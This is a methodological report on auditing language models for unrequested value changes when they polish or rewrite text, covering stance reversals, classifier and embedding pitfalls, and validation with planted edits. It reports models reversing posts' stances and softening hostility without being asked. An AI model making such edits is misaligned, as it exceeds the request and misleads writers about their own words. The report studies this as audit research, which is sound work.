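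Atheism was again an exception. The models' answers to direct questions about it were favourable, but their edits moved posts against it. An auditor therefore can't replace an analysis of the edits with an opinion survey of the model.

The researchers also checked that their scores responded to a bias they had introduced deliberately. They told Gemma 3 12B to hold views ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, then had it edit the same kinds of posts. As the instructions became more liberal, the bias towards Clinton rose and the bias towards Trump fell. The bias in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed as the instructions became more conservative.

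This is good evidence that the scores can detect a change in a model's political slant, but it doesn't show that a score of zero means no bias. If the classifiers added 0.05 to every polished post, all seven results would be 0.05 too high but still in the right order.

The study also simulated how opinions spread through real social networks. The shift in average opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the bias introduced by a single round of edits, though this figure depends on assumptions about how people influence each other. The researchers also audited a feature on X that uses the model Grok to explain posts. They found that its explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, mainly because of an instruction about challenging mainstream narratives.

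### Posts that changed sides

The main analysis excludes any post whose stance the edit reversed, on the grounds that users would be unlikely to publish it. These cases matter most for an audit, because a writer in a hurry may not notice the change, and a reversed opinion is about as serious as an unrequested normative edit can get.

Tsirtsis and colleagues report these reversals separately. The table gives the percentage of posts that the classifiers placed on the opposite side after editing.

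| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: for → against | Gemma 3 12B: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Abortion | 1.7% | 16.6% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

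GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma, but its reversals on feminism and climate change were just as one-sided. It was the only one of the nine models whose reversals on atheism went mostly towards "in favour". Reversals about Trump were roughly balanced for both models in the table.

Some of the reversals are clearly real. One tweet mocked the idea that "ice cracking in the summer" was alarming and tagged climate change as a hoax. Ministral 3 8B took the alarm literally and replaced the tag with a call for climate action. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote a tweet calling abortion murder as a post with a pro-choice hashtag. But the researchers picked these examples as illustrations, and no human readers checked how many of the other reversals were genuine.

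### Opinion or tone?

A simple left-wing bias would explain the results on feminism, abortion and Clinton, but not the movement towards Trump. Models may instead make posts more positive, and the classifiers may mistake a positive tone for support. That would explain the movement towards both politicians. It could also explain the result on atheism, because several of the paper's examples of posts "against" atheism are expressions of faith, which an upbeat rewrite would make more devout. The increase in positive words that Abdulhai and colleagues found in edited essays is consistent with this explanation.

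Other evidence counts against a general drift towards positivity. *CLEAR* (2025) measured sentiment in arguments that Llama 3.1 had rewritten. Nearly half became noticeably more negative and just over a quarter more positive, and average sentiment moved slightly towards neutral.

Hostility is a better candidate. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, asked four open-weight models to polish messages that people had already rated for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and sentiment. They trained a classifier for each quality and measured how much of the signal survived:

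retention = agreement with human ratings after polishing ÷ agreement before polishing

If a classifier's scores correlate with the ratings at 0.8 for the originals and 0.4 for the polished versions, retention is 50%. After Llama 3.1 8B polished the messages, retention was 42% for toxicity and 67% for politeness, but 100% for sentiment and 98% for topic. Polishing made hostile messages harder to identify, even though negative messages still read as negative.

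Anger could distort a stance score. If tweets against feminism tend to be angrier than tweets in favour, the "against" average will partly reflect anger. Removing an insult would then move a post towards "in favour" even if it still opposed feminism. Scoring control edits that remove insults but keep the opinions would show whether this happens.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Greco and colleagues found almost no change in moral intensity when models revised or rewrote texts, while Tsirtsis and colleagues found consistent bias. Differences between the models can't fully explain this, because both studies included Llama 3.1 8B. In the first study, the model's revisions changed the texts' average moral intensity by only 0.018, but in the second, when it improved posts against feminism, the classifiers placed 52% of the results on the other side.

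Moral content scores and stance scores measure different things. An edit can reverse a post's stance on abortion but keep its references to harm, and the post's care score may barely change. The choice of measure matters even when the model, messages and request stay the same. In Chen and Chen's results, toxicity lost more than half its signal under those conditions, while sentiment lost none. A finding of "little change" therefore applies only to the quality measured.

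The two studies also used different texts. Half of the texts in the moral-content study raised no moral concern before editing, while every post in the stance study took a side on a contested topic. A model has more opportunity to change an opinion in a text that expresses one.

The requests probably mattered too. Tsirtsis and colleagues found the larger effects even though only they told the models to preserve meaning. They also asked for more engaging posts of two or three sentences, which encourages a model to add emphasis and new material to a short tweet. The prompt "Please, revise the following text" encourages this less. In Chen and Chen's study, for each additional 10% of a message's words that a model changed, toxicity retention fell by 9.7 percentage points and politeness retention by 7.8 points, but sentiment retention fell by less than one point. If the posts in the stance study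 were more heavily rewritten, larger changes would be unsurprising.

The studies also averaged their results differently. Tsirtsis and colleagues kept topics separate and gave each one a fixed direction. Greco and colleagues pooled texts on many topics and then averaged over five foundations, so topic-dependent biases could have averaged out.

A change can be both small and consistent. Greco and colleagues call the intensity changes they measured negligible, but the change was positive for 10 of the 12 models when revising and for 11 when rewriting. Tsirtsis and colleagues emphasise that the biases they found are statistically significant, but a small bias can also be significant. Scoring the same edit pairs for both moral content and stance would remove the differences in texts and requests, and show how much of the disagreement between the two studies remains.

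## From a changed measurement to a changed value

Moral-content and stance scores stand in for something a text expresses, and so do the word counts and distances that the other methods produce. Suppose a model corrects the grammar of 1,000 messages, and the share that a classifier flags as hostile falls from 28% to 17%. To conclude that the model made unrequested normative edits, an auditor has to accept five premises:

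1. The measurement moved by more than chance would produce.
2. It responds to the values in a text, and not merely to style, length or topic.
3. It is equally accurate on the originals and the edited versions.
4. The request did not license the change.
5. The change exceeds what human editors do to the same texts under the same request.

The conclusion is unsupported if any of these five is false. An auditor who is 90% sure of each, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be about 59% sure that all five are true (0.9⁵).

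In clear cases, the wording of the prompt shows whether the request allowed a change, and hired editors can provide the baseline. The premises about chance, values and accuracy are easier to overlook because a program returns a number whether or not they are true.

### Did the measurement move?

A scorer can label the same text differently on different days. When Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku label about 60,000 comments a second time, 2.4% of the labels changed. At that rate, if a model returned 1,000 texts untouched, about 24 would still appear to have changed. Roughly half of those would look softer and half harsher, so the average would barely move. But if an auditor cited the dozen or so "softened" texts as examples, they would be showing only the scorer's inconsistency.

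The edits also vary between runs. In van Nuenen's repeated revisions of 50 stories, the typical style marker scored 0.83 for consistency and causal connectives scored 0.66, where 1 means the runs matched perfectly. One edit of a text is therefore weak evidence of how the model usually edits it.

Larger samples reduce chance error in an average, but they don't correct for a scorer that makes the same mistake on every polished text. With enough pairs, that mistake will produce a statistically significant difference.

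### The six test pairs under each method

The table applies the four families of methods to the test pairs from earlier in the report. The entries for the three counting methods follow from the sentences, but those for classifiers are predictions that an auditor would have to test.

| Pair | Stylometry | Register analysis | Lexical-shift statistics | Classifier scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Comparison reversed, hedge dropped | Same function words in the reversed clause | Lost hedge, if the list includes "perhaps" | "Perks" and "cons" give way to "benefits" and "drawbacks" | Same sensitivity class; stance score could go either way |
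| (b) "Illegal" becomes "undocumented" | Same function words, longer average word | Slightly more formal, because of the longer word | Both labels appear among the changed words | Stance may move; sensitivity may fall |
| (c) "Must" becomes "may wish to" | Tiny change in "must", "may" and "to" | One necessity modal lost, one infinitive gained | "Must" falls, "may" and "wish" rise | Same sensitivity class; support may look weaker |
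| (d) Call for balance added | Large change, since the text doubles in length | One more infinitive, which counts as persuasion | "However", "important" and "sides" appear | Stance may move towards the middle |
| (e) Manager removed | One "the" lost, one "were" gained | One agentless passive gained | "Manager" disappears | Little change, since "ignored" remains |
| (f) Contractions expanded (control) | "It" and "is" rise: false alarm | Less conversational: false alarm | "Can't" gives way to "cannot": false alarm | Sensitivity may fall by a class: possible false alarm |

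None of the counting methods separates the five value changes from the control edit. The list of changed words comes closest to being useful, because it shows a reader where to look. The reader must still judge each change, although some, such as replacing "can't" with "cannot", are obviously harmless.

Pair (a) would be even harder to detect if the model had only swapped the student's own words, giving "the cons do not outweigh the persistent perks", without also choosing more formal nouns. Every word count would then be the same, so Delta, the register scores, the log-odds table and any value lexicon would show no change, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence would be 0.

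The real edit hardly registers either. In the quoted part of the sentence, four words disappeared ("perks", "persistent", "cons" and "perhaps") and two new ones arrived. If none of them appears elsewhere in an essay of average length, 516 words, then:

JSD ≈ ½ × (4 ÷ 516) + ½ × (2 ÷ 514) ≈ 0.006

The corresponding distance, its square root, is about 0.08. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, probably on the distance scale, so this reversal would not stand out from ordinary rewording.

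Expanding contractions has the opposite problem, since this harmless edit can change a score more than a normative edit does. Suppose a 500-word essay contains ten contractions, or 20 per thousand words, and the reference collection averages 10 per thousand with a standard deviation of 10. If a model expands all ten, the z-score for contractions falls from 1 to −1, and the essay's score on Biber's first dimension drops by 2.0. In the earlier letter to a school board, turning four duties into suggestions lowered the persuasion score by only 1.2.

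An auditor can reach the right conclusion for the wrong reason when an edit changes the length of a text. In pair (d), the original has ten words, one of which is "should". The edit adds an 11-word call for balance, which lowers the rate of "should" from 100 to 48 per thousand words. An auditor might conclude that the edit weakened the recommendation. That is a fair description, but an added sentence about the council's opening hours would have lowered the rate in the same way.

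Some published measures are open to the same objection. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) measures a comment's hostility by averaging the embeddings of all its words and taking the cosine similarity to the word "hate". Averaging discards word order, so "I hate the ban, not the people" and "I hate the people, not the ban" get the same score. Every word also affects the average, so replacing casual words with formal ones could change the score even if the hostility stayed the same.

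### Embedding similarity as a test of meaning

Researchers often use embeddings of whole texts to check whether an edit preserved the meaning. Two studies of model edits used the same embedding model, MiniLM-L6-v2, and drew opposite conclusions.

Abdulhai and colleagues embedded each student essay before and after revision. They plotted the results using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The students' own revisions moved the essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further, mostly in the same direction, and into a region that no human essay had occupied. The researchers concluded that the models had changed what the essays meant. They report similar results with other embedding models.

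Van Nuenen calculated the cosine similarity between each personal story and its rewrite. GPT-5.4's rewrites averaged 0.90, Claude's 0.85 and Gemini's 0.84. Random pairs of texts averaged 0.22, and pairs from the same source averaged 0.28. He concluded that the models had mainly changed the form of the stories rather than their content.

These measurements are compatible, because a model's revision can be further from the original than a human revision would be, yet much closer to it than an unrelated story is. The studies reached different conclusions because they used different standards of comparison, and neither standard isolates values. A rewrite could reverse every judgement in a story and still score well above 0.22, because it only has to keep telling the same story.

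The common direction in which the essays moved is also ambiguous. The models may have pushed them towards supporting self-driving cars, as Abdulhai and colleagues suggest, or given them all the same formal style. If the shift reflected a change in opinion, essays that already supported the cars should have moved less than essays that opposed them, so comparing the two groups would help settle the question.

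By default, MiniLM-L6-v2 ignores everything after the first 256 word pieces, or roughly the first 200 words. Unless the researchers changed this setting or split up the student essays, the conclusions of most essays had no effect on the plot.

### Negation, reversal and shared wording

Embeddings often place a sentence close to its own negation. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity, used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair, and checked whether the original first sentence was closer to its negation or to the second sentence.

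When people rated the partner as very different, the negation was closer in 99.27% of cases, on average across the embedding models. This may be reasonable, since "The horse is not white" has more in common with "The horse is white" than a sentence about something else does. But the negation was still closer in 51.57% of cases when the partner was roughly equivalent in meaning. Even when the partner was nearly a paraphrase, it was closer than the negation in only 77.25% of cases. In one example, people rated the similarity of two headlines about polar bears and obesity at 0.96. One embedding model scored that pair at 0.88, but scored the first headline and its negation at 0.96.

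Longer texts dilute a negation further. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grants. The sentences differ only in whether funding "may" or "may very well" be available. Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. This is a single example, but most essays are much longer than these sentences.

The main reason for these results seems to be that cosine similarity follows shared wording, and a reversal usually keeps more of the wording than a paraphrase does. One way to measure shared wording is:

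overlap = different words found in both texts ÷ different words found in either

Changing "illegal" to "undocumented" in pair (b) leaves a word overlap of 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. Expanding the contractions in pair (f) leaves 10 ÷ 14, or 0.71. A measure based on word overlap would therefore rate the harmless edit as slightly larger than the contested one.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a program whose task was almost the same as an auditor's. The program compared an instruction with a rewritten version and raised an alarm if their cosine similarity fell below 0.60. It raised no alarms for the 15 faithful rewrites or for the 56 that broke the meaning. One of those 56 changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in a rule about patients with chest tightness, and it scored 0.96.

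A stricter cutoff would hardly have helped. Frias calculated the AUC, which here is the probability that a harmful rewrite moved the embedding further than a faithful one. For rewrites that weakened "must" to "should" (pair (c) is a stronger example), the AUC was 0 in one set of texts, meaning that every faithful rewrite moved the embedding further than every weakened one, and 0.125 in another. For negations, the AUC was 0.43 and 0.44, slightly worse than guessing.

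Frias then wrote test sentences in which reversals and faithful paraphrases shared the same number of words with the original. The two best embedding models now distinguished reversals from paraphrases with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, but the one in the original program stayed close to chance. So some embeddings contain information about reversals, but differences in wording normally hide it. The test sets had only ten pairs of each kind and came from a single project.

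Replacing the embeddings with a classifier that judges whether one sentence contradicts another didn't solve the problem. Its AUC was 0.83 on one set of rewrites but only 0.53 on a set from a separate writing session.

*MOLDCAST* (2026) reports a better result for embeddings. Its test uses Wikipedia revisions in which changing a fact turned a sentence that supported a claim into one that refuted it, or the reverse. The researchers paraphrased each sentence by translating it into another language and back. The paraphrase was closer to the reversed sentence than to its own source in only 1.2% of cases. But 61% of the revisions changed a number and 21% changed a name, while only 1% added or removed a negation. The test also lets the program compare the paraphrase with both the original and the reversed sentence, which an auditor who has only one edited version can't do.

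An embedding model that detects one kind of reversal may miss another. *Perceptual Reality Transformer* (2025) tested MiniLM on sentences built from templates. MiniLM always ranked a paraphrase above a negation, but never above a sentence in which a small change of wording altered the duration, motion, location or agency.

Stance is also hard to detect from similarity alone. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested how well embedding models find arguments for or against a claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the results were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Extra training on opposing arguments reduced this to 2%. In another set of arguments, though, the same training increased the share of results that took the requested side but addressed a different claim, from 5.6% to 12.9%.

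Tsirtsis and colleagues used the same embedding model as one of the five behind their stance scores. On its own, it classified the stance of 85–87% of human-written texts correctly. They had prompted it to classify stance and compared each text with the average of labelled texts on each side. Embeddings can therefore support a stance score if an auditor has labelled examples for the topic. The similarity between an original and its edited version is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't show which of their many differences matters.

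### When the scorer is less accurate on one version

A measurement that is sensitive to values can still mislead if its errors differ between the original and edited versions. In this invented breakdown of the 1,000 messages, the model made the prose more formal but left every hostile message as hostile as before.

| | Truly hostile | Hostile messages flagged | Other messages flagged | Total flagged |
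|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 200 | 160 (80%) | 120 (15%) | 280 (28%) |
| Edited versions | 200 | 130 (65%) | 40 (5%) | 170 (17%) |

The classifier misses more hostility when the prose is formal, and it raises fewer false alarms about harmless messages. Both differences lower the total, so the classifier reports a fall of 11 percentage points when nothing has softened:

false change = 0.2 × (65% − 80%) + 0.8 × (5% − 15%) = −3 − 8 = −11 points

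About three quarters of the false softening comes from the harmless messages because there are more of them. An auditor who checked the classifier only on hostile texts would miss most of it.

Errors that stay the same in both versions are much less serious. If the classifier always flagged 80% of hostile messages and 15% of the rest, then:

reported change = (80% − 15%) × true change

If the edits had halved the number of hostile messages from 200 to 100, a true fall of 10 points would appear as 6.5. The classifier would understate the softening but wouldn't invent it. Yue and Vance prove a general version of this result. Constant errors shrink a difference between groups of texts, and only errors that vary between the groups can create or reverse one. (This assumes that the scorer flags hostile texts more often than harmless ones.)

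Their example shows how easily this can escape notice. At every level of a thread, 10% of the comments are toxic. A scorer flags 80% of them, but it also flags 5% of the harmless comments at the top level and one percentage point more at each level below. Measured toxicity therefore rises by 0.9 percentage points per level. The scorer's overall agreement with the true labels is 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and many researchers would accept that. In their news comments, even a scorer with an agreement of 0.9 could have produced any result from a fall of 1.30 percentage points per level to a rise of 1.65.

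Their pronoun experiments come closest to testing differential error on edit pairs. When they changed "you" to "they" in replies that few or no raters had called toxic, the share that Claude Haiku flagged fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. Mechanical replacement can produce odd sentences, so they also had another model paraphrase the replies while keeping the meaning, tone and politeness. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the paraphrases that kept "you" and 18.1% of those in the third person.

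Raters had hardly objected to the original replies, so by their standard there was little toxicity to remove, even if "You're lecturing a fence post" is arguably ruder than "They're lecturing a fence post". A model that edited out direct address could therefore appear to soften about one harmless reply in eleven.

There is less direct evidence about formality. Ferrara and colleagues found that two of their prompted scorers, Gemma and Ministral, tended to label GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases Formal/Polite whatever the original's class. Three others, Phi, OLMo and Qwen, often assigned the original and the paraphrase the same class. They all scored the same sentences, so the amount of softening an auditor reported would depend heavily on the scorer. Polished wording alone may have led Gemma and Ministral to assign the politest class, but the study didn't test this separately.

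Translation may cause similar errors. *Ideological discrepancy between Facebook pages and shared news* (2026) scored posts in the original Portuguese for this reason. It cites earlier research in which translating Brazilian Portuguese into English artificially lowered toxicity scores, particularly for very toxic comments.

The stance scores are open to the same doubt. Tsirtsis and colleagues measured their classifiers' accuracy only on human-written texts, so their results don't show how accurate the scores are on posts that a model has polished.

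A human-edit baseline removes differential error only if people and models change the style equally. If human editors made the prose more formal, but less so than the model did, the same classifier might report a false fall of 4 points for them and 11 for the model. The auditor would then report a false excess of 7 points. In the student essays, the models cut far more pronouns than the students did, even when asked for "minimal" edits.

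### Regression to the mean

Another false pattern, regression to the mean, can appear even when the scorer is equally accurate on both versions. An extreme score is often partly due to an error in that direction. The scorer is unlikely to make exactly the same error on a new version of the text, so the second score tends to be less extreme.

In this simulation, a model rewords 12 texts without changing how hostile they are. Four texts have a true hostility score of 4, four have a score of 5, and four have a score of 6. Each of the scorer's ratings is one point too high or too low, and every combination of errors occurs equally often.

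| Score of original | Number of texts | Average true hostility | Average score after editing | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | +1 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | +1 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 | −1 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | 6 | −1 |
| All texts | 12 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The model did not tone down hostile texts or sharpen mild ones, although the table seems to show both. The average change over all 12 texts is correctly 0. Grouping the texts by their edited scores would reverse the pattern, and the texts with the highest scores would appear to have become more hostile.

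Ferrara and colleagues grouped sentences by the original's label, and their results show the same trend, from +0.16 for Formal/Polite to −1.7 for Taboo. The symmetry test described earlier rules out regression as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how much of each figure is due to regression.

If GPT-4o-mini had changed nothing and labelling mistakes in the originals caused all the shifts, about 85% of the sentences the experts labelled Taboo would really have to be Informal to produce the −1.7 shift (0.85 × −2 = −1.7), which is hardly believable. The +0.16 shift for polite sentences would need only 16% of them to be Informal, which is quite possible because the boundary between polite and casual language is so vague. We can therefore be confident that the model softened obscene language, although the size of the effect may be overstated, but the slight coarsening of polite language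 could be entirely due to labelling mistakes.

The same caution applies to the finding that translation lowers toxicity scores most for very toxic comments. If the researchers sorted the comments by their original scores, regression to the mean would produce some of that pattern.

Grouping texts by something other than the measurement avoids the problem of regression to the mean. In van Nuenen's study, contractions fell most in oral histories (an effect of −1.15), less in Reddit posts (−0.53) and least in written recollections (−0.11). This also looks like a pull towards the middle, since transcribed speech is the most informal of the three. But errors in counting a story's contractions don't affect which source it came from, so regression can't easily explain the difference.

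### Samples chosen because the classifier was right

Regression can also enter through the choice of texts. Tsirtsis and colleagues used only posts that their classifiers had placed on the correct side, and Greco and colleagues kept only texts whose moral labels from the classifier matched the human ones. Some of those texts passed because the classifier labeled them correctly by chance, although the filtering seems like a sensible precaution.

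Suppose a classifier puts 85% of posts on the correct side, and its mistakes depend entirely on wording. An auditor who keeps only the correctly classified posts starts with 100% accuracy. If a model then rewords the posts without changing any opinions, accuracy falls back to 85%, and 15% of the posts appear to have changed sides. In practice, fewer posts should appear to change sides, because some mistakes come from a post's unusual argument rather than its wording, and the auditor has already excluded those posts.

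This gives a way to judge the reversals in the stance study. For Donald Trump, the classifiers were 85% accurate, and Gemma 3 12B appeared to reverse 7.9% of posts in one direction and 7.7% in the other. Random errors could produce reversals of that size and balance. For feminism, accuracy was about 82%, but Gemma appeared to reverse 60.8% of posts opposing feminism and only 0.4% of those supporting it, which random errors can't explain.

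GPT-5.6 Luna is a harder case. It appeared to reverse 18.8% of posts against feminism and 0.9% of those in favour. The first figure is close to the classifiers' overall error rate of 18%. If the classifiers made most of their mistakes on posts against feminism, selection could explain much of the difference. The published accuracy figures combine the two sides, so they don't show whether this happened.

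### Why a balanced test is less exposed

The main result of the stance study, the average change over both sides of a topic, is less vulnerable to regression than the reversals are. Regression pulls posts in favour down and posts against up. If it moves each side by 0.04 on average, the two effects cancel in a balanced sample. A real bias of +0.10 moves both sides the same way, so it survives:

| | Regression only | Real bias only | Both together |
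|---|---|---|---|
| Posts in favour | −0.04 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| Posts against | +0.04 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| Average of the two sides | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

An auditor who studied only posts against the position would overestimate the bias, and one who studied only posts in favour would underestimate it. An unequal mix of the two also skews the estimate. With 150 posts against and 50 in favour, the plain average over all 200 posts would be +0.02 even if there were no real bias.

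The cancellation also depends on the classifier making errors of similar size on both sides. If posts against a position are harder to classify, perhaps because more of them are sarcastic, regression might move them by +0.08 and posts in favour by only −0.04. The average would then show a false bias of +0.02.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also left out posts that appeared to change sides. This removed some of the posts that moved furthest towards the middle, so opinions can look better preserved than they were. The results were similar when they put these posts back, so the directional bias doesn't depend on leaving them out.

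However, balancing the sample does not correct differential error. If a classifier wrongly scores an upbeat tone as support, a model that makes every post more upbeat will appear biased toward support.

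## Validating an audit

An auditor who already knows the right answer for some edit pairs can count how often a method gets them wrong, and use those counts to correct the final result. Validation has six steps:

1. Sample real editing requests and collect the model's edits.
2. Add planted edits and control edits.
3. Have people label pairs without knowing which version is the original, and report how well they agree.
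4. Use the labels to estimate the scorer's error rates, separately for originals and edited versions.
5. Fix the analysis in writing before scoring the main sample.
6. Score the main sample and correct the estimate.

### Sampling real requests

An auditor can use a collection of difficult texts to find what a model gets wrong, but needs a random sample of real requests to estimate how often it does so. The sample should keep each prompt exactly as the user wrote it. The auditor should also report grammar requests separately from looser ones, because a combined rate would depend on the mix of the two in the sample.

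Suppose a model makes unrequested normative edits in 5% of pairs, and the auditor wants a margin of error of two percentage points. If people read every pair and make no mistakes, the sample size is:

pairs needed = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin² = 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 456

The 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval, which here would run from about 3% to 7%. Halving the margin of error to one percentage point would take about 1,825 pairs. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, so ten edits of each of 46 essays would give a less precise estimate than edits of 456 different essays.

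### Planted edits and control edits

If 5% of pairs contain a normative edit, a sample of 456 pairs has only about 23, too few to show which kinds a scorer misses. The auditor can plant as many examples of each kind as needed and use them to measure the scorer's sensitivity, the share of normative edits it flags. The auditor can also add harmless control edits to measure its specificity, the share of harmless edits it leaves unflagged.

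Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, gives a good model for a planted-edit test. Kaliutau took 80 short passages and changed one qualifier in each. Forty changes concerned modality (how possible or certain something is), 29 concerned frequency or quantity, as in "some streams" to "all streams", and 11 concerned precision, as in "roughly" to "exactly" 1.5 percent. Four language models then judged whether the altered passage preserved the original's meaning, under three conditions:

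- Bare: the rest of the passage stayed the same.
- Rewrite: Gemma 4 31B reworded the rest of the passage but kept the sentence with the planted edit word for word.
- Checklist: the judges saw the same rewrites, with an added instruction to check qualifications, negation, frequency, scope and similar details.

Every planted edit changed the meaning, so each approval was a mistake. The table shows the number of false approvals out of all usable verdicts.

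| Judge | Bare | Rewrite | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

For the main comparison, Kaliutau used only passages with a usable verdict in both conditions. Rewriting the surrounding prose raised false approvals by 60.0 percentage points for DeepSeek, 35.1 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 23.3 for GLM. The checklist then lowered them by 76.0 points for DeepSeek, 54.5 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 24.0 for GLM.

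In the bare condition, the planted edit is the only difference between the two texts, while in a rewrite the judge has to find it among many harmless differences. But judges sometimes found the edit and approved it anyway. One passage said that people often mistake familiarity for understanding, and the planted edit changed "often" to "always". DeepSeek rejected this edit in the bare condition but approved it in a rewrite, describing the shift as minor. The checklist may have helped so much because it told judges that such changes count.

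### Testing a paired difference

Kaliutau used McNemar's test to check whether chance could explain the differences. The test ignores passages that received the same verdict in both conditions. If rewriting had no effect, the other passages should be equally likely to switch in either direction, like coin tosses. For GLM, 17 passages gained approval after rewriting and none lost it:

p = 2 × (½)¹⁷ ≈ 0.000015

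The 2 accounts for an equally lopsided result in the other direction. Running eight tests makes a false alarm more likely, so Kaliutau applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by eight, the next by seven, and so on. All eight corrected p-values remained below 0.001.

The same test can compare a model with the human-edit baseline. Suppose a model and a human editor each correct the same 456 texts. Only the model changes the values in 20 texts, and only the editor changes them in 6. McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.009, so chance alone would seldom produce so large an imbalance.

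### Limits of the planted-edit test

Of 960 planned calls to the judges, 36 gave no usable answer. Kaliutau had set standards in advance for completeness and for performance on the controls, and only three of the eight comparisons met them all. But the missing answers couldn't have reversed any result. Even in the worst case, GLM would still have risen by 15 points.

The controls were easy to judge. One added a heading to the original, and the other explicitly denied what the original claimed. Judges approved 909 of the 924 texts with an added heading and rejected every denial. But a judge that rejected every rewrite would have scored perfectly on the planted edits, and the test included no faithful paraphrases. It therefore can't show whether the checklist also made judges reject good rewrites.

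A review of 24 rewrites found a possible change of meaning besides the planted edit in 20 of them, so the checklist may have rejected some rewrites for reasons unrelated to that edit. One annotator chose all the edits, and one model wrote all the rewrites. The passages came from language models, so they may differ from people's own drafts.

The planted edits changed epistemic commitments (how certain, general or precise a claim is) rather than moral ones, which is the biggest limit for auditing normative edits. A judge that misses a change from "often" to "always" might be better or worse at catching a change from "cruel" to "unfortunate". An auditor could repeat the design with value changes like those in pairs (b) to (e), placing each one in both otherwise unchanged prose and rewritten prose. Faithful paraphrases that people have checked would make better controls.

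### Collecting blind labels

People also need to label a random sample of the real pairs. The annotators should see the two versions in random order, without the scorer's verdict. They should first decide whether the versions differ in their value judgments, blame or recommendations. After they have decided, the auditor should reveal the prompt and which version came first, and ask whether the request allowed the change.

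At least two people should label each pair, so that the auditor can measure agreement. Raw agreement is misleading when normative edits are rare. Suppose two annotators label 100 pairs. Both mark the same three as normative, and each also marks two that the other doesn't. They agree on 96 pairs, but if each had marked five at random, they would still have agreed on about 90. Krippendorff's alpha allows for this:

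alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance = 1 − 4% ÷ 9.5% ≈ 0.58

An alpha of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so 96% agreement is less impressive than it sounds.

High agreement between people doesn't show that a model judge is reliable on the same task. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 language models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science. They found no significant correlation between how well people agreed on a task and how often the models' labels led to wrong conclusions.

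### Estimating error rates separately

A judge that reads both versions together and decides whether the values changed has one sensitivity and one specificity. A classifier that scores each version alone has one pair of error rates for originals and another for edited versions, a problem called differential measurement error. The auditor therefore needs human labels for both originals and edited versions, and each set should include texts with and without the quality being scored. Checking the classifier only on human writing leaves its error rates on edited versions unknown.

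An audit may need to divide edited versions further, by how heavily they were rewritten. In Kaliutau's test, DeepSeek caught 61 of 73 planted edits (84%) in otherwise unchanged passages but only 17 of 77 (22%) in rewritten ones. A single sensitivity figure for all edits would have been too low for the first group and too high for the second.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

An auditor can reasonably choose among many judges, prompts and cutoffs, and different choices can lead to different conclusions. Baumann and colleagues used their model labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than another's. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels, and with smaller models about half did. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

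Deliberate manipulation was even easier. In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no significant effect, Baumann and colleagues could find a combination of model and prompt that produced one. They could reverse the direction of a real effect in 68.3% of cases. An auditor who tries several prompts and keeps the most striking result could do the same by accident.

Before seeing any results, the auditor should write down the judge's exact version, the prompt, the cutoff, the kinds of value change that count, and the rules for excluding texts. The auditor should also write down how to decide whether a change was requested. The auditor can still explore other choices afterwards, but should report all of them and label them as exploratory.

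### Correcting the rate

Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 5% of 10,000 edit pairs contain a normative edit.

| | Pairs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Normative edits | 500 | 450 |
| Harmless edits | 9,500 | 475 |
| Total | 10,000 | 925 |

The judge flags 9.25% of the pairs, nearly twice the true rate. Fewer than half of the flags are correct (450 ÷ 925 ≈ 49%), because harmless edits are much more common. Someone should read each flagged edit before the auditor presents it as an example.

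The Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests, recovers the true rate:

corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 ÷ 0.85 = 5%

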